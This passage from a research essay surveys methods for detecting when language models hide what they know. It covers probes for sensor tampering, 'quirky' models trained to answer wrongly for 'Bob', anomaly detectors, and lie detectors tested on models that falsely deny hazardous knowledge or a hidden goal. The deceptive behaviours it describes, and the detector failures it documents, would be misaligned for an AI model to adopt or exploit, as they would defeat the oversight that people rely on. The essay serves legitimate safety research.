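This resembles the relaxed version of Marks's problem, with one extra source of information. If a robber hacks one of three sensors, the readings contradict each other, and something like tampering has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these contradictory cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognize tampering that fooled every sensor. The probe was the best technique on the stories and the edited texts. On the diamond programs, it was one of four techniques that beat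 the simple baselines. On the programs with tests, the simple baselines beat every more elaborate technique, though even a probe trained on the true labels did poorly there.

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well the four techniques did on the diamonds. They write in their discussion of the results that none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary table they report that all four did. The failure was clearer on the stories, where some probes fitted to the trusted set did worse than chance on the untrusted set, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

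The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The contradictory readings are still useful for tracing, because they give an investigator examples where *T* = 1 without requiring anyone to recognize a successful theft. The investigator can use those examples to look for the tampering computation. This only works if failed attempts leave traces, and Roger and colleagues acknowledge that failed attempts leave none in two of their four datasets.

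### Models with two known ways of answering

Mallen and Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, took a different approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a result if its first digit is one higher than it should be.

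Mallen and Belrose fitted linear probes to Alice's easy questions, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so the labels don't determine which one a probe tracks. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's hard questions. The best method, which takes the difference between the two class averages, reached an average AUROC of 0.72. The model's own answers to these questions scored 0.59, and its answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.80. The probes therefore recovered much of the information about the correct answer that the model represented but did not output.

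Probes in the middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe had at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over chance on familiar questions. If the best AUROC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, this rule selects the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

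This rule is a crude way of choosing among almost equally accurate detectors by their source. It has the weakness that Christiano and colleagues found in preferring reporters that read early, although nothing in these models was designed to exploit it. Mallen and Belrose also proposed the rule because they had seen middle layers generalize better, so its success on the same models is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance would be.

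### Attributions compared with plain activations

Mallen and Belrose also used quirky models to test the Alignment Research Center's plan to flag cases where a model reaches its prediction by an unusual mechanism. They built a detector from Alice's easy questions alone and had it flag anything unlike them. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.94.

Part of this success may have come from recognizing the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names that the model treats like Alice and 16 that it treats like Bob, with no name appearing in both the trusted and test data. They compared detectors that use activations with detectors that use attributions, which are estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference for "yes"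 over "no". The table gives average AUROCs for two ways of measuring how unusual an example is.

| What the detector uses | Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Distance from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Isolation from nearby trusted examples | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Distance from the trusted average | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Isolation from nearby trusted examples | 0.850 | 0.730 |

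Attributions did about as well as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. But attributions and activations picked up different information. Across datasets and layers, the performance of the two activation methods correlated at 0.97, while that of an activation method and an attribution method correlated at 0.60. Sometimes activations did no better than chance while attributions did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

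An undated progress report from EleutherAI compares activation and attribution detectors on Mistral. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the activation detector scored 0.568 and the attribution detector scored 0.908. On questions about city populations, the activation detector had a perfect score and the attribution detector scored 0.927.

Simple ways of combining the two detectors didn't help, even though the detectors have different strengths. Across all the datasets, activations alone scored 0.871, averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843, and joining the activations and attributions before looking for anomalies gave 0.850. On the sentence task, joining them gave 0.468, slightly below chance, although attributions alone had done well.

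No method worked on every model and task. In some cases, this was probably because the fine-tuned model hardly distinguished between the two groups of names. That doesn't explain the poor detection on the sentiment questions, where the model did distinguish between them.

The attribution detectors may also have missed relevant parts of the model, because they covered only attention heads or, in some versions, the effect of those heads on a probe. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between the last two MLPs seemed to play a large role in switching between the two behaviors on several datasets. Patching only the heads could not have revealed this connection.

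These experiments are only a partial test of choosing by provenance, because the detectors measured whether a pattern was unusual and did not identify any part of the model as "belief" or "world state". They still give a reason for caution, because information about what influences an answer is partly independent of the activations but has not so far been reliably better than them.

### When many explanations pass the same tests

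A more basic objection is that an explanation can pass every test and still be one of thousands that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including:

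- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85. The neurons in these parts could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 45,543 ways, an average of about 536 per part. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

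The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. Another is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. A third is to require it to pass several different kinds of test. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node. The problem may not affect large models trained on complex data,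 but Méloux and colleagues think someone would have to show why it disappears.

The first reply is the most convincing for detectors. The verdict depends on a single number, the score when the world state is off and belief is on. Two explanations can differ at every intermediate step and still give the same score.

The same objection applies to choosing which activations count as "belief". Several choices might pass the same checks, and holding a different set of activations fixed can change the result. Suppose that detector A from case 1 has a belief share of 0.10 with one reference and 0.45 with another, equally well-supported reference. With the second reference and the same unexplained share, its score in a theft could be as high as 0.65, and A fails. The investigator should apply the decision rule with every reference that passed the checks, and abstain unless the verdict is the same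 for all of them.

### Cheaper ways to compare detectors

Tracing takes a lot of work, so it is worth doing only if it adds something to simpler methods. The simplest is to run both detectors on a lot of unlabelled data and see where they disagree. If they disagree on one input in 10,000, a million inputs will produce about 100 disagreements, few enough for people to investigate each one carefully. A handful of reliable labels could then be enough to choose between the detectors. Tracing is more useful when nobody can work out the right answers, or when the detectors don't disagree on any of the available data.

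A developer can also find some errors without tracing, by testing detectors on many kinds of deception. Moustafa and colleagues trained lie detectors on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on other kinds of lies. A logistic probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model was trying to convince someone of a falsehood about itself. When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, the same probe scored 0.13, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A new probe fitted to half of that dataset, using the model's response to a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half. The information needed to separate the lies from the honest answers was therefore available, but the original probe had learned something that ranked them in the wrong order.

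Larger and more varied training data may prevent some of these failures. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false, and in nearly all of these, the transcript itself or common knowledge shows that it is false. A careful reader could therefore label the training data, so a detector that imitated one would fit it well.

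Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the detectors on lies that no reader could identify. They used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a detector that relied only on what a reader could infer could not tell the lie from the honest denial. Their most complex probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

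A constant difference in scores between the two models could alone produce this separation. But in a related test, probes distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which a constant difference between models would not explain. This is encouraging evidence that training on ambiguous data can produce a detector that uses knowledge the model has and a reader lacks. However, the evidence concerns a model's knowledge of its own goals, so a detector could pass this test and still follow accepted opinion about the outside world. Most of the training transcripts are also artificial.

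### Using both detectors

A developer who can't choose between two detectors could keep both. Mallen and Belrose point out that a detector can be useful even if it is no more reliable than existing methods, provided it makes different mistakes. Moustafa and colleagues suggest combining specialized probes or routing each input to the probe that suits it.

How to combine the two detectors depends on which error matters. In a theft, the direct translator scores 0 and the human simulator scores 1, so their average is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. Raising an alarm whenever either detector outputs "absent" would catch the theft, but it would also produce more false alarms, because each detector adds its own.

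Combining detectors only helps if they fail on different inputs. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10 percent of thefts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same theft 1 percent of the time, but if both depend on the same belief computation, they miss the same 10 percent. Tracing could be more useful for choosing which detectors to combine than for picking a single one, because it can show whether two detectors have separate sources before anyone has seen them fail.

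### Evidence that other people will accept

Even a correct verdict may not persuade the people who have to act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to trigger a costly response, such as withdrawing a model. According to the essay, decision-makers would probably not be convinced if a well-supported method predicted terrible consequences from an action but nobody could understand how they would come about, even after an explanation. The essay argues that the evidence probably has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand.

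Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal evidence. Such evidence can help people find an input on which the model does something clearly bad, or support one interpretation of behavior they have already seen. Staff who trust it can change their own precautions, and a company could commit in advance to respond if a particular method gives a warning. Redwood cautions against searching too hard for incriminating inputs, since enough optimization might make any model look misaligned.

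Choosing between detectors requires less persuasion than shutting down a product, because only the team that runs them has to accept the choice. Persuasion becomes harder later, if the chosen detector raises an alarm about something nobody can verify. The developer would have a stronger case if the trace had already predicted specific errors that people could check. For example, the investigator might predict that detector B will output "present" when a certain kind of screen is in front of the camera. The team can then build that scene, put a fake diamond behind the screen, and check B's output.

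### A blind trial

To find out whether tracing works, one team could prepare pairs of detectors of known origin and another could try to choose between them.

The first team would start with models like EleutherAI's, where it knows the right answers on the difficult cases. It would fit many detectors to the ambiguous data, using different layers, penalties and fitting methods, and test each on the cases where truth and output differ. Detectors that happen to turn out good or bad make a better test than ones built to read a single variable, because real detectors are likely to read a mixture of variables. The detectors in each pair should be equally accurate on the ambiguous data. Some pairs should contain two bad detectors, so that the investigators can't assume one of them is right.

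The second team would receive the model, the ambiguous data and the detectors, but no information about how the detectors performed elsewhere. Before starting, it would register its references, interventions and decision rule. For each pair, it would choose one detector, reject both or abstain. A third team would get the same pairs and the same amount of time, but would use only simpler methods, such as searching unlabelled data for disagreements between the detectors.

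The trial also needs a baseline that uses only each detector's layer, penalty and fitting method, because Li and colleagues found that facts about training predicted their models' behavior better than attention patterns did. That advantage did not hold in new settings, so some pairs should come from models and fitting methods that none of the teams has seen before.

Each team would get two scores, one for how often it made a choice and one for how often its choices were right. If the tracing team chose in 20 of the pairs with one good detector and was right in 15, guessing would do at least that well only about 2 percent of the time. A team that chose in only three pairs and was right every time would give much weaker evidence of skill, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight.
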